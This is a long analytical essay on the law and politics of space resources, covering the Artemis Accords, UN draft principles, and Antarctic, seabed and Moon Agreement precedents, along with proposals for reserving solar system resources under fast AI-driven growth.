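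Neither China nor Russia has signed the Artemis Accords. In 2020 Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, said that attempts to privatise the Moon were illegal and that Russia would not accept them. China gave no official response to the Accords at the time, though commentators in its state media compared them to colonialism. At the UN, China joined developing countries in asking for particular attention to those countries' needs. While two of the leading space powers object, nobody can plausibly claim that practice has established the agreement of all the parties to the Outer Space Treaty.

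China may drop its objection once it has something to mine. It has already brought lunar samples home and has plans for mining. It can oppose rules made in Washington and still want to keep the ice its own machines dig up. If it extracts ice and treats it as its property, its conduct will support the American reading of the treaty, even if its diplomats still object. Chinese officials would then gain more from disputing the safety zones than from disputing extraction.

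### The UN working group

The UN's space committee has its own process for settling the question. In 2021 it created a working group on space resources to draft recommended principles and suggest next steps, possibly including rules. The United Nations' *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025) appeared in March, before a two-week session in May. Mexico's delegate welcomed it and reaffirmed the principle of non-appropriation, according to the record of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 64th session*. Mexico has also signed the Artemis Accords, so at least one government sees no conflict between these positions.

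The July 2025 *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, by the group's chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed, separates the subjects on which delegations broadly agreed from those on which they didn't. The broadly agreed part confirms that all states are free to conduct space resource activities and that none may appropriate outer space. It also has two provisions that would go beyond the treaty.

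One draft provision would require states to give due regard to countries that can't yet take part in using space resources but may wish to later. The treaty's duty to consult does little for these countries. The draft would at least recognise their interest in what is left, though it doesn't say how much anyone must leave.

The other requires states to restore the areas they have mined to their original condition, as far as practicable. The drafters seem to have had a site on a large body in mind. A company could fill in a pit on the Moon, but it could not restore an asteroid that it had turned into solar panels, and it would presumably argue that restoration wasn't practicable.

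Much of the text was still in square brackets, which mark wording that delegations hadn't agreed on. One bracketed passage would exclude "satellite orbits, radio spectrum, solar energy" from the definition of space resources. Another would confirm that the principles create no binding rights or obligations. One member also proposed that states consider an international body to monitor compliance, but Freeland and Ahmed list this among the proposals the group had not yet discussed in detail.

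Whether extracting space resources amounts to national appropriation was still in dispute that autumn. *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), a comment by Space Renaissance International, an observer organisation at the UN committee, responds to a draft published on 15 October. That draft included the sentence that extraction "does not inherently constitute" national appropriation among the points without a common understanding. Dozens of governments had signed almost the same sentence in the Artemis Accords, but a few objectors can keep it out of a text that needs consensus.

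At its April 2026 session, the group agreed on how it would work but deferred the substance. Delegates agreed to go through the preamble, the definitions and the principles in order, according to the United Nations transcript. The chair and vice-chair were to circulate a consolidated draft by early September, and the group planned up to six more meetings, starting on 24 September, before the next annual session. It hopes to reach consensus by 2027, six years after it was set up, on principles that may not be binding. An industry that doubled every eight months would grow about 500-fold in six years.

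### Bases, reactors and a lunar city

A year of activity at lunar bases could create more practice than the working group can discuss in five years. President Trump has directed NASA to build a Moon base and establish a lasting presence there. China and Russia agreed in 2021 to plan a joint research station. SpaceX announced in February 2026 that it would prioritize a lunar city, according to *Who Legally Owns the Land When SpaceX Builds a City*, a Space Settlement Institute page that campaigns for private land claims. The company is aiming for an uncrewed landing as early as 2027 and a self-sustaining settlement within a decade. Elon Musk had called the Moon "a distraction" about a year before the announcement, so these dates may change.

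A base with a nuclear reactor would have a particularly good reason to keep visitors away, because a rocket landing nearby could spray the reactor with dust and rock. Other governments would therefore probably accept a wide safety zone around it. If the operator placed the reactor beside one of the few good ice deposits, the zone could close the deposit to everyone else for as long as the reactor ran, without the operator ever having to claim the ice. Other states could object that the reactor can stand somewhere else, but they would need to do so before construction began, because moving it afterwards would be dangerous and expensive.

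The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* argues that access will matter more than possession once regular activity in space begins. Whoever runs the fuel depot, communications relay or docking hub can set inspection rules, fix approach routes and decide who gets served first. The essay expects early conflicts over docking priority, radio frequencies or the right to exclude an unsafe craft. Insurers could become regulators, because a station without insurance would struggle to dock or borrow money. The UN's draft definition of space resources covers none of this, though a company controlling the only depot near the lunar pole might have more power over rivals than one that owned the ice.

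Charles Miller, a space entrepreneur who led Trump's transition team on NASA, proposes giving many of these tasks to a public body, an international Lunar Development Authority chartered and led by the United States. It would survey the ground, set standards and build shared infrastructure before private tenants moved in. His model is the street grid planned for New York in 1811, when most of Manhattan was undeveloped. A shared grid could prevent a scramble for the best plots. But Manhattan, unlike the Moon, already had a recognised government, and China is unlikely to let an American-led authority decide where it may build.

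### The case for property and the case against

A lunar mine would cost a great deal before it sold anything, so a company that can't exclude rivals from its site may decide not to start. In Marginal Revolution's *Moonsteading*, the economist Alex Tabarrok expects practice to solve this problem gradually. The American Homestead Act gave settlers title in return for developing the land, and he thinks the order on the Moon will be "development first, title later". The first step is ownership of extracted resources, which he considers widely accepted already. He expects governments then to tolerate exclusive operating zones, grant long concessions, and finally allow companies to trade development rights around fixed installations.

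His sequence describes well how subsequent practice could turn a right to ice into something close to a right to land. Each step looks like a small extension of the one before. The first step is less secure than he suggests, because the UN working group couldn't agree on it in 2025. A government that opposes the last step also has reason to resist the earlier ones, even if it doesn't object to them in themselves.

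The Space Settlement Institute opposes waiting to establish title to land in space. It argues that the Moon produces nothing worth shipping to Earth, so land is its most valuable asset, and that a town needs land sales and mortgages to attract other businesses. Its proposed Space Settlement Prize Act would have the United States recognise permanent settlements' claims to the land around their bases. The institute says this is compatible with the treaty because, in some legal traditions, people can acquire land by using and occupying it, without a grant from a sovereign.

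The institute's argument is difficult to make about a treaty that bans national appropriation "by means of use or occupation". The institute says the word "national" leaves private settlers outside the ban, but its bill would have American courts uphold title to part of the Moon. The Belgian delegate's remark in 1966 also suggests that several negotiators thought they had ruled out private title. The bill would have more effect as practice than as an interpretation of the existing text. If Congress passed it and other countries copied it, the treaty's meaning might shift towards allowing private title.

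In *Property Rights in Space*, the economist David Friedman considers when property is worth having. Ownership encourages people to make things and look after them, and it settles who can use something scarce. But it costs money to enforce, and if the thing already exists, people waste resources racing to claim it. Friedman cites an argument that homesteading consumed much of the value of American land because settlers moved in to secure ownership before farming was worthwhile. The same could happen on the Moon if governments rewarded whoever landed first.

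By these tests, an untouched asteroid is a poor candidate for ownership. Nobody has to produce it, and Friedman thinks there are enough asteroids to last for centuries. He would still let anyone who lands on an asteroid own it, as in a mining claim, because finding out what it contains takes effort. He assumes demand stays small compared with supply. If industry doubled every few months, an abundant resource could become scarce within a few years, and his landing rule would give the whole asteroid belt to whoever had the most probes.

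Common Wealth rejects the project as an enclosure of common land. It argues that because only a few companies can reach space resources, a rule that lets anyone take them in practice gives them to those companies, and that the resulting wealth increases inequality on Earth. The report also objects to industry's role in writing the rules. The Hague working group, which proposed principles for space resources in 2019, had industry representatives among its decision-making members, and industry-linked organisations have observer status at the UN committee.

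The report weakens its case by claiming that, until recently, people read the treaty as banning all appropriation of space resources, when Vance had told the Senate the opposite in 1979. But the point about access doesn't depend on that history. If everyone holds a right but only three or four organisations can use it, the benefits will go to those organisations unless they have to share the proceeds.

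Governments could give investors security without giving them permanent title. Common Wealth describes a proposal by Rebecca Lowe for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, in which an international committee would rent out lunar plots for limited periods. A company that needs thirty years to recover its costs doesn't need to keep the site after that. Expiry dates, if someone could enforce them, would also stop early practice from turning into permanent rights.

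### From grams to asteroids and sunlight

The laws and agreements so far differ greatly in how well they would extend to large-scale industry:

| Act or text | One lunar site | A whole asteroid | A swarm of solar collectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Act of 2015 | Company owns the ice it extracts | Company owns all the material, with no upper limit | Company owns the metal; no mention of sunlight |
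| NASA's soil purchases | Precedent for selling soil | Same precedent, for two billion times the mass | Little bearing |
| Safety zones | Others stay clear of one operation | Others stay clear of the entire asteroid | Others stay out of the best orbits, if states extend the idea that far |
| UN draft principles | Restore the site, consider latecomers | Consider latecomers; restoration is impossible | Cover the mining, but exclude sunlight if the bracketed wording survives |

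Ownership of extracted material extends most easily to mining an entire asteroid, because the American Act applies regardless of the size of the mine. Safety zones exclude others more completely on a small body. A zone a kilometre wide covers a tiny part of the Moon but all of an asteroid 100 metres across. Together, the zone and the right to extract would give the company almost all the powers of an owner until it had mined the whole asteroid.

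There is almost no state practice on rights to sunlight in space. Friedman suggests that the valuable property in a Dyson swarm would be a share of the Sun's output, measured as an angle of its light, so shading someone else's collectors would violate a right. No government has proposed such a rule, and the UN group may define its subject in a way that excludes solar energy. Governments are therefore moving towards letting companies own the metal for a swarm without discussing who may use the light. This helps latecomers in one way, because no precedent yet favours whoever builds the first large swarm.

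Practice could matter even where no court can enforce the law. Friedman points out that people without a common government can still respect property if they all recognise the same claims and expect others to defend them. Even an unfair rule can work this way if it is the one everyone already knows, so early practices on the Moon have some chance of carrying over to the asteroids.

A country without rockets can still influence state practice, because official statements count as practice too. The word "inherently" in the Accords makes this easy for signatories. A government could declare that it accepts small mines but considers removing most of a celestial body, or shading a large part of the Sun, to be appropriation. If several dozen governments said the same, a company that wanted to consume an asteroid could no longer cite their silence as acceptance.

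## Earlier attempts to hold shared territory in reserve

Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, nothing a country does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can create, support or weaken a claim to sovereignty. The United States has had a station at the South Pole, where most of the claimed sectors meet, since 1956, but its presence there in the 65 years since the treaty took effect has not strengthened any claim it might make. Under a similar rule for the Moon, a company could run a mine for fifty years without strengthening anyone's claim to the ground.

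Governments have also tried to hold the deep seabed and the Moon in reserve, meaning that nobody may take their resources until an agreed time, event or decision. Intelsat, which ran the first global satellite network, is a looser precedent because its members used the network from the start and put off deciding who should control it permanently.

| | What governments put off | What could end the wait | Who decided meanwhile |
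|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica | Sovereignty and, since 1991, mining | For sovereignty, nothing specified; for mining, an amendment and a binding mining regime | States that do substantial research there, by consensus |
| Deep seabed | Mining | Agreed mining rules | Members of the International Seabed Authority, without the United States |
| Moon | Rules for exploiting resources | Exploitation being "about to become feasible" | Each government for itself |
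| Intelsat | Permanent control of the network | A conference in 1969 | Mainly the United States |

### Antarctica

Under the Antarctic Treaty text published by the United Nations, the seven states with territorial claims kept them, but no party has to recognise another's. The claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* notes that the United States and Russia also maintain a "basis of claim".

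The Antarctic Treaty didn't deal with mining. In 1988, after six years of talks, the parties concluded a convention that would have allowed mining under strict controls, but it could take effect only if every country with a territorial claim in Antarctica joined. Australia decided not to join, and France sided with it, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*. In 1991 the parties instead agreed on the Madrid Protocol, which bans all mineral activity except scientific research.

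The ban on Antarctic mining has no expiry date, though people often think it ends in 2048. According to the explanatory notes to Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013* (2013), changing the Protocol before then requires the unanimous agreement of the Consultative Parties, the states with a vote under the treaty. From 2048 any of them can call a review conference, which could adopt a change by majority, but all 26 states that had a vote in 1991 would have to ratify it. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* adds that the parties could lift the ban only if a legal regime for controlling mining was already in force. A state may leave the Protocol, on two years' notice, only if a change to the ban has been adopted but hasn't taken effect within three years.

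These rules favour governments that want to wait. A government that wants to mine has to persuade all the others and help write a mining code, and any one of them can block mining by withholding its agreement.

The Antarctic mining ban has probably succeeded more because of the low commercial value of mining there than because of how it was drafted. Ice covers about 98% of the continent, and in 1991 no company had a mine there. The same governments have shown less restraint over profitable resources. Fishing fleets take hundreds of thousands of tonnes of krill a year from the surrounding ocean under a separate convention, and China and Russia have repeatedly blocked proposals for new marine reserves there.

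It also helped that the few countries able to break the rules were the ones that made them. Only twelve states, including both superpowers, negotiated the treaty, and a newcomer earns a vote by doing substantial research on the continent. In the 1980s Malaysia led a campaign at the UN against this arrangement, which it saw as a rich countries' club. The complaint was fair, but a wider body would have given votes to many states that could not mine and might have lost the few that could.

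Inspection made cheating harder in Antarctica. Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty opens all areas, stations and equipment to inspection "at all times", without the advance notice and reciprocity that the Outer Space Treaty requires. An Antarctic mine would also need ships, fuel and years of construction, so even inspectors who came once a decade might arrive before it produced anything.

### The deep seabed

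The seabed reserve began with a UN resolution that most of the countries able to mine there opposed. In December 1969 the General Assembly declared in *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969) that states and companies were "bound to refrain" from exploiting the seabed beyond national jurisdiction until an international regime existed, and that nobody should recognise claims to it. The resolution passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions. But such resolutions don't normally create legal obligations, and the industrial states that voted against this one didn't consider themselves bound.

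A year later the Assembly declared the same area the common heritage of mankind, with no votes against. Under this legal principle, a territory's resources belong to humanity and must be managed and shared internationally. The declaration was easier to support than the moratorium because governments hadn't yet settled what sharing would require them to give up.

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention created the International Seabed Authority to control seabed mining, with a commercial arm called the Enterprise that could mine on humanity's behalf. A company from an industrial country had to propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority then kept one half for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The company didn't know which half it would get, so it had reason to divide the area fairly.

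Industrial states objected more to the terms than to the principle. The convention required companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise, capped production to protect mines on land, and allowed a later conference to change the mining system by a three-quarters vote that would bind even states that disagreed. The United States refused to sign. In 1994 governments adopted an agreement that removed the forced technology sales and the production caps, made the Enterprise operate on commercial terms, and made it easier for groups of states with large interests to block decisions.

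Most industrial states then joined, but the US Senate never approved the convention. The Authority has kept a place open for the United States ever since. In July 2026 its members elected Italy to the governing council on the understanding that Italy would give up the seat if the United States joined, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

The International Seabed Authority has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001 but still has no rules for commercial mining. By July 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or pause. Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that no company has applied to the Authority to mine commercially and that commercial-scale seabed mining hasn't begun anywhere.

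The Authority's slowness in writing mining rules was probably not the main obstacle to seabed mining, since American companies had another legal route and no one tried it in earnest before 2025. A US law of 1980, meant to fill the gap until a treaty took effect, allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license mining in international waters, but NOAA has never issued a commercial permit. Greenberg Traurig's *NOAA Finalizes Changes to Deep Seabed Mining Regulations* says that poor economics and a lack of technology and environmental data limited demand. International law may still have deterred some investors, because an American permit would have been worth less if other countries refused to recognise it. Many of the Authority's contractors have also spent far less on exploration than they planned, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that they blame the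 missing rules.

That April, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up seabed mining. In January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together, and The Metals Company's American subsidiary did so the next day. The company used the application to expand its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). American officials argue that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, subject to reasonable regard for other states. The Authority and the European Commission reject this.

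Alberts and Alegría mapped the claims in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a part of the Pacific rich in metal-bearing nodules. The areas that companies have requested or received from the United States equal about half the area that the Authority has designated for mining. Some overlap areas under contract with the Authority, and some overlap areas it reserves for developing countries.

The Metals Company has interests on both sides of the dispute, because its subsidiaries in Nauru (now Naoero) and Tonga hold exploration contracts from the Authority for part of the area that its American subsidiary wants to mine. Greenpeace says the company's American applications used data gathered under those contracts. When the Authority asked contractors about possible breaches of their obligations, the two subsidiaries went to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the tribunal for such cases. In July 2026 the tribunal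 ordered the Authority to explain its procedure and told both sides not to aggravate the dispute. The Authority's members couldn't agree to ask the tribunal for an opinion on whether mining outside the convention was lawful.

In late 2026 the reserve was still intact, but only just. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining*, updated in July, lists no commercial permits and only two exploration licences, both issued in 1984. NOAA has since certified an exploration application from The Metals Company, which lets the application proceed but doesn't grant a licence. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) reports that conservation groups sued on 30 September, complaining that the agency had withheld the relevant documents from the public. In November the company said it expected a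 decision by mid-December on certifying its combined application, according to Boursorama's *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification pour la demande consolidée*. It hopes to have its permit by the end of March 2027.

### The Moon Agreement

The 1979 Moon Agreement calls the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, but leaves the rules that would define the phrase for later. In Article 11, the parties promise to set up an international regime for exploiting those resources when exploitation "is about to become feasible". The promise also covers the other bodies in the solar system, apart from Earth.

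The agreement is unclear about what may happen before then. Unlike the 1969 seabed resolution, it has no explicit moratorium. It bars ownership of resources "in place", which American officials took to mean that companies could own what they removed. A government that disagreed could reply that early mining would defeat the purpose of the promised regime. The agreement also doesn't specify who decides when exploitation is about to become feasible. To attract investors, a mining company might claim that this point had arrived, while its government insisted that the work was still experimental.

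For an investor, this uncertainty was worse than a known tax, because a company might spend twenty years developing a mine and then find that a new regime required it to hand over a large share of the proceeds, or its technology. American opponents could point to the seabed talks, where negotiators were drafting such terms under the same principle, the "common heritage of mankind". The L5 Society, which campaigned for settlements in space, lobbied hard against the Moon Agreement, and the Senate never voted on it.

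The Soviet Union disliked the phrase "common heritage" too, and resisted it for years. It accepted the final text at the UN but didn't sign. China also stayed out. All three countries could already explore the Moon under the Outer Space Treaty, so joining would only have obliged them to bargain over an advantage they might one day have. Countries without rockets had little to gain from an agreement that no country with a lunar programme had joined.

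The agreement has 17 parties. Saudi Arabia left in January 2024, less than two years after signing the Artemis Accords. In 2020 President Trump instructed American diplomats to object if anyone treated the agreement as customary law.

Putting off the details was still reasonable. In 1979 nobody had found ice at the lunar poles, so a detailed code might have regulated the wrong things. The seabed negotiators wrote detailed rules for a mining boom that never came, and governments had to rewrite them twelve years later. The Moon Agreement's weakness is that it has no clear rule for the waiting period and no way to decide when the wait is over.

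### Intelsat

In August 1964 the United States and its partners, many of them in western Europe, signed interim agreements founding Intelsat, a global communications satellite system. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created, managed the system and held 61% of the shares. Votes were proportional to investment, so the United States could block any decision. But the agreements required the governing committee to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, with a conference to follow.

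The wait didn't delay the technology. Intelsat's first satellite was in orbit within eight months of the signing. The permanent agreements took longer than planned. Negotiators met from February 1969 to 1971, and the agreements came into force in February 1973. They capped any one member's share of the vote at 40% and transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat's own staff over six years.

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar use this history as a model for temporary institutions that could govern a possible international project to build advanced AI. Governments would start on terms that the leading country will accept and commit to renegotiating them by a set date. This would let them begin without first agreeing on a permanent division of power.

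The United States kept its promise partly because it still needed the other members. An international phone call needs a ground station at each end, so an American network with no foreign partners would have had few customers. The Europeans could also threaten to leave, and France and Germany were already planning their own communications satellite. A country that needed no partners would have had much less reason to meet a deadline it had agreed to.

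### Why the reserves lasted, and what fast growth would change

Low commercial value did the most to protect Antarctica's minerals and the seabed. Rapid AI-driven growth would probably remove that protection first. A company with self-replicating machines could profit from breaking a reserve before it had sold anything. There might also be little warning. Governments largely ignored the American seabed licensing law for more than forty years, and then companies filed about a dozen applications in eighteen months.

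Governments had time to argue because industry developed slowly. Thirteen years passed between the seabed moratorium and the convention that was supposed to replace it. A space industry that doubled every eight months would grow about 740,000-fold in that time. Even leaving the Madrid Protocol, which takes at least five years from the adoption of a change to the ban, would give such an industry time to grow about 180-fold. A promise to write rules when exploitation is "about to become feasible" works only if negotiations move faster than the industry, and none of these negotiations would have been fast enough for an industry growing at that rate.

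Dependence on other countries also restrained first movers. Comsat needed foreign phone companies, and a seabed miner needs ports, processing plants and buyers, some of them in countries that might refuse its cargo. A space industry would not face that restraint once it could expand using its own output, without parts from Earth.

Inspection would still help, but inspectors would have to visit far more often than they do in Antarctica. AI could make constant monitoring cheap. Access is the harder problem, because no state has a right to inspect collectors in open space. A state would also have to be able to respond quickly to what it found.

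AI's effect on the number of capable states is less clear. If only two countries could build industry in space, they might reach a bargain more easily than the twelve states that negotiated the Antarctic Treaty. If only one could, it would have no rival to bargain with. If the technology spread to dozens of states and companies, any that stayed outside an agreement could do what the United States is now preparing to do on the seabed.

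Legal design depends least on the speed of economic growth. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty needed no inspectors, budget or mining code, and it let every government keep its own view of who owned what. The Madrid Protocol's ban on mining in Antarctica stays in place if talks to change it fail. Neither rule could stop a first mover that no longer cared whether others recognized its claims. But both were easiest to agree on while no one was mining Antarctica, and no one is mining the Moon or the asteroids yet.

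## Proposals to reserve space resources until later deliberation

Anyone proposing to reserve space resources has to specify which resources are off limits for now, what would end the wait, and who decides. The proposals so far range from a ban on all use of space resources to a single rule about craft that leave the solar system.

| Proposal | What stays in reserve | What ends the wait | Who decides |
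|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on owning or using space resources | Everything beyond Earth, or certain types or amounts | An expiry date or a new agreement | Governments that joined the ban |
| UN approval | Anything without approval | Approval, case by case | UN members |
| Norms | Whatever governments regard as off limits | A change in what governments tolerate | No formal body |
| "If-then" rule | Nothing until a trigger, then whatever the rule covers | Not specified | Governments, in advance |
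| Consent for missions beyond the solar system | Everything outside the solar system | Broad international consensus | Governments |
| Reauthorisation clause | Whatever the law containing it covers | Failure to renew the law, for example after 20 years | Whoever has to renew it |
| One-eighth rule | Seven-eighths of the solar system's usable material | An end to exponential growth, or a reliable way to stop it | Negotiators for everyone with a stake |
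| Long reflection | Other stars, along with other irreversible choices | Enough confidence about what is valuable | Humanity as a whole |
| Staged release, from *AI 2040* | 90% of space resources at first | Fixed dates: another 10% after a century, another 10% after a millennium, and so on | Whoever sets the schedule |
| Release by shells | Everything more than 1,000 light-years away | A contest or civic process for each later shell | People alive at the time |

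### Bans, approvals and triggers

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse list a ban on owning or using space resources, UN approval, and informal norms as options, without choosing among them. A total ban would sacrifice the most. Forethought points out that leaving space resources alone would lower the ceiling on industrial growth by a factor of about a billion, because almost none of the Sun's light reaches Earth. Companies that wanted power from orbit or metal from asteroids would oppose a ban from the start.

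UN approval would let some projects go ahead. But if the UN's space committee made the decision, one government could block a rival's mine indefinitely, because the committee works by consensus. Norms wouldn't require a vote, but a company could ignore them without breaking the law.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that "if-then" agreements could take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. These agreements are attractive because a government that doesn't expect a space boom gives up very little by agreeing to rules for one.

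Both triggers need definitions. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest marking the start of an intelligence explosion at the point when AI has automated 50% of machine learning researchers' labour. AI companies would hold most of the evidence for this, and a company with a space business would have a reason to report a figure below the threshold.

The 1% trigger is even more sensitive to definitions, because the usual measures of the space economy include satellite services and rocket launches. Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, cite a 2016 report that valued the space economy at about $323 billion, and world output of $71.6 trillion in 2012. On those figures, the space economy was already about 0.45% of world output, so satellite internet could trigger the rules before anyone had mined anything. If only industry that uses material from beyond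 Earth counts, the share today is close to zero.

Measuring the space economy against Earth's is also awkward because the result depends on how fast both grow. If AI made factories on Earth and in space double at the same rate, the space economy would never get any closer to 1% of Earth's, however large it became. If Earth's economy stood still and space industry doubled every eight months, space industry would overtake it less than four and a half years after passing 1%. A threshold in tonnes processed or watts collected would avoid the comparison with Earth, but space industry could still grow just as fast after passing it.

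Whatever the threshold, governments would have to write the restrictions in advance and make them apply automatically. If reaching 1% only triggered negotiations, the leader would enter the talks knowing how much it stood to lose.

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose requiring broad international consensus for missions beyond the solar system. They think such a clause might get into a new space treaty without much objection, since hardly anyone in space law is working on the subject. Forethought also suggests allowing only missions verified to be scientific. That would protect research, but verification would be difficult because a small science probe could carry the "seed" of a civilisation. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no obvious reason why a seed would have to weigh more than about ten grams, and they calculate that two grams of storage as compact as DNA could hold maps of a million human brains.

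Slowing AI down, as *AI 2040* recommends, would postpone the rush into space even if there were no rules about space. Governments would have more time to negotiate, but they would still have to agree on who may take which resources once the delay ended.

### One-eighth of the solar system

Elvis and Milligan propose that humanity use no more than an eighth of the solar system's exploitable material while economic growth remains exponential. They chose an eighth because, once that much is used, three more doublings would exhaust the supply. At 3.5% growth a year, roughly the rate at which iron use has grown since the early industrial revolution, use doubles every 20 years, so people would have 60 years to move to an economy that needs no new material.

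A smaller fraction would give more warning. But Elvis and Milligan argue that a small error in the estimated growth rate becomes a large one over five doublings, and that people who gave warning that early might seem to be raising a false alarm.

The limit would let miners use an eighth of the asteroid belt's iron, which is more than a million times Earth's known reserves, or about 600,000 times if they leave the four largest asteroids alone. Elvis and Milligan estimate that an industry growing at 3.5% a year would take about 400 years to reach the limit.

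Their 60 years of warning depends entirely on slow growth. The table starts with a million tonnes of space industry, treats the industry's mass as the amount of material used, and uses their estimate of 3 × 10¹⁸ tonnes for the asteroid belt.

| Doubling time | From a million tonnes to an eighth of the belt | From an eighth to exhaustion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | about 770 years | 60 years |
| 1 year | 38 years | 3 years |
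| 8 months | 26 years | 2 years |
| 1 month | just over 3 years | 3 months |

The same problem affects any trigger based on the share used. To get $T$ years of warning from an industry that doubles every $d$ years, the rule has to start at a share of

$$s=2^{-T/d}$$

If resource use doubles every year, a trigger that gives 60 years of warning must be set at about one part in 10¹⁸ of the total resource. For the asteroid belt, that is 2.6 tonnes, so a single mining robot could set it off.

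A trigger based on the time left would work better when growth rates change. Suppose governments agreed to stop expansion when, at the current growth rate, ten years remained before exhaustion. Expansion would stop at 71% of the total with a 20-year doubling time, but at about 0.1% with a one-year doubling time. Elvis and Milligan state a similar but more general principle that people shouldn't expand past the last point at which a later generation could still make an emergency stop.

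Inspectors would need recent figures, because if industry doubled every month and companies reported once a year, the share of the asteroid belt in use could grow from 0.003% to about 12% between reports.

Reserving space resources would also require deciding what to count. Elvis and Milligan would measure surface area for planets and large moons but mass for asteroids, and would allow heavier use in one place in return for restraint in another. Material from Ceres, the largest asteroid, might count double to encourage companies to mine elsewhere. They prefer negotiation to central command because they doubt that any authority could control the entire solar system. Negotiation would be slow, though, because every choice of weights would make some company richer.

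A more serious gap is that the rule limits the use of solid bodies but not of sunlight. If half of the permitted eighth of the belt were suitable for collectors, a company could obey the rule and still capture roughly half the Sun's light, using collectors as thin as Armstrong and Sandberg's film at Mercury's distance from the Sun. This estimate doesn't allow for struts. Elvis and Milligan say that a Dyson sphere may be out of reach under their limit, but their calculation assumed iron girders.

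The rule could also protect whoever is already ahead. Elvis and Milligan say the eighth belongs to humanity as a whole, but they don't divide it among countries. If it went to whoever used it first, a leader with a five-year head start and an eight-month doubling time would get 99.5% of it. The rest of the solar system would be off limits to latecomers, who might be worse off than with no rule unless governments had set aside parts of the permitted eighth for them.

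In *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?*, Likavčan (2025) objects to the idea of wilderness in space and criticises writers such as Woodruff Sullivan, who would forbid physical or biological harm to any planetary body. Likavčan regards the solar system as a construction site that includes Earth and its life, and treats conservation as one form of construction. He prefers practical protocols to absolute duties. His objection hardly affects the one-eighth rule, since Elvis and Milligan mainly want to avoid running out of resources and would allow trade-offs between places.

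### The long reflection

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out its values before it expands irreversibly. One reason for it, according to *The most important thing we'll ever do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that whoever gets to space first could lock in present values. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early statements of the idea, many of them by MacAskill. MacAskill points out that Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, and that people today may be making mistakes just as bad.

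MacAskill imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable before anyone moves to other star systems. Others have suggested waiting between a few centuries and millions of years. A wait of 10,000 years would put only about 0.0002% of the now-reachable galaxies out of reach, by Ord's figures.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord makes the reflection the second phase of a three-part plan. Humanity first reaches "existential security", where the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low. It then reflects until it is sufficiently confident about the broad shape of what it wants, and only afterwards sets about achieving its potential. Ord hopes to avoid a single point of control. He guesses that existential security requires only the minimum of binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

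Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that a long reflection would require far more control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, which a government can try to do without managing everyday life. When many people make similar ordinary choices at the same time, the combined effect can within a few decades become extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such change for centuries would require coordinating the whole world so closely that the arrangement could fairly be called a world government.

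Hanson also thinks the reflection might never end. People who grew up in a static world of debate would come to see it as proper, even ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going.

Felix Stocker raises a related difficulty in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a global government or a single dominant power, but whether to create either is the sort of decision that people were supposed to reflect on first.

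The argument about world government is much weaker against a reserve that covers only other stars, because governments would have to stop self-replicating craft from leaving the solar system but wouldn't have to control what people invent, believe or do with their own planet. Hanson himself accepts that people might be able to slow change in a few limited areas for a limited time.

Interstellar probes are also relatively easy to delay. A participant in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of Hanson's post, thinks nobody could hold back a treatment for ageing for a thousand years, because too many people would want it, but that people might delay a very expensive technology with no clear benefit to those paying for it. Someone who pays for a probe to another galaxy will get nothing back for millions of years.

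Another participant would forbid only changes that nobody could reverse even in principle, and would allow those that are hard to reverse. Hanson replied that with enough money and coordination, hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible. His point is fair for customs and institutions but applies poorly to a self-replicating probe travelling at nearly the speed of light.

His worry about a reserve that never ends is harder to answer. If ending it required the agreement of 190 governments, and each had an independent 5% chance of refusing, they would all agree about once in 17,000 attempts. Their decisions would probably not be independent, but a unanimity rule would still let each government demand concessions in return for its agreement.

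Forethought suggests reversing the default with a reauthorisation clause, under which a law or institution lapses unless people renew it. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years because he believed the earth belongs to the living. Forethought suggests 20 years, or a period measured by how much computation has taken place. Measuring by computation would suit a world in which AI did most of the thinking, but a government that wanted the reserve to end could make the period end sooner by running more computers.

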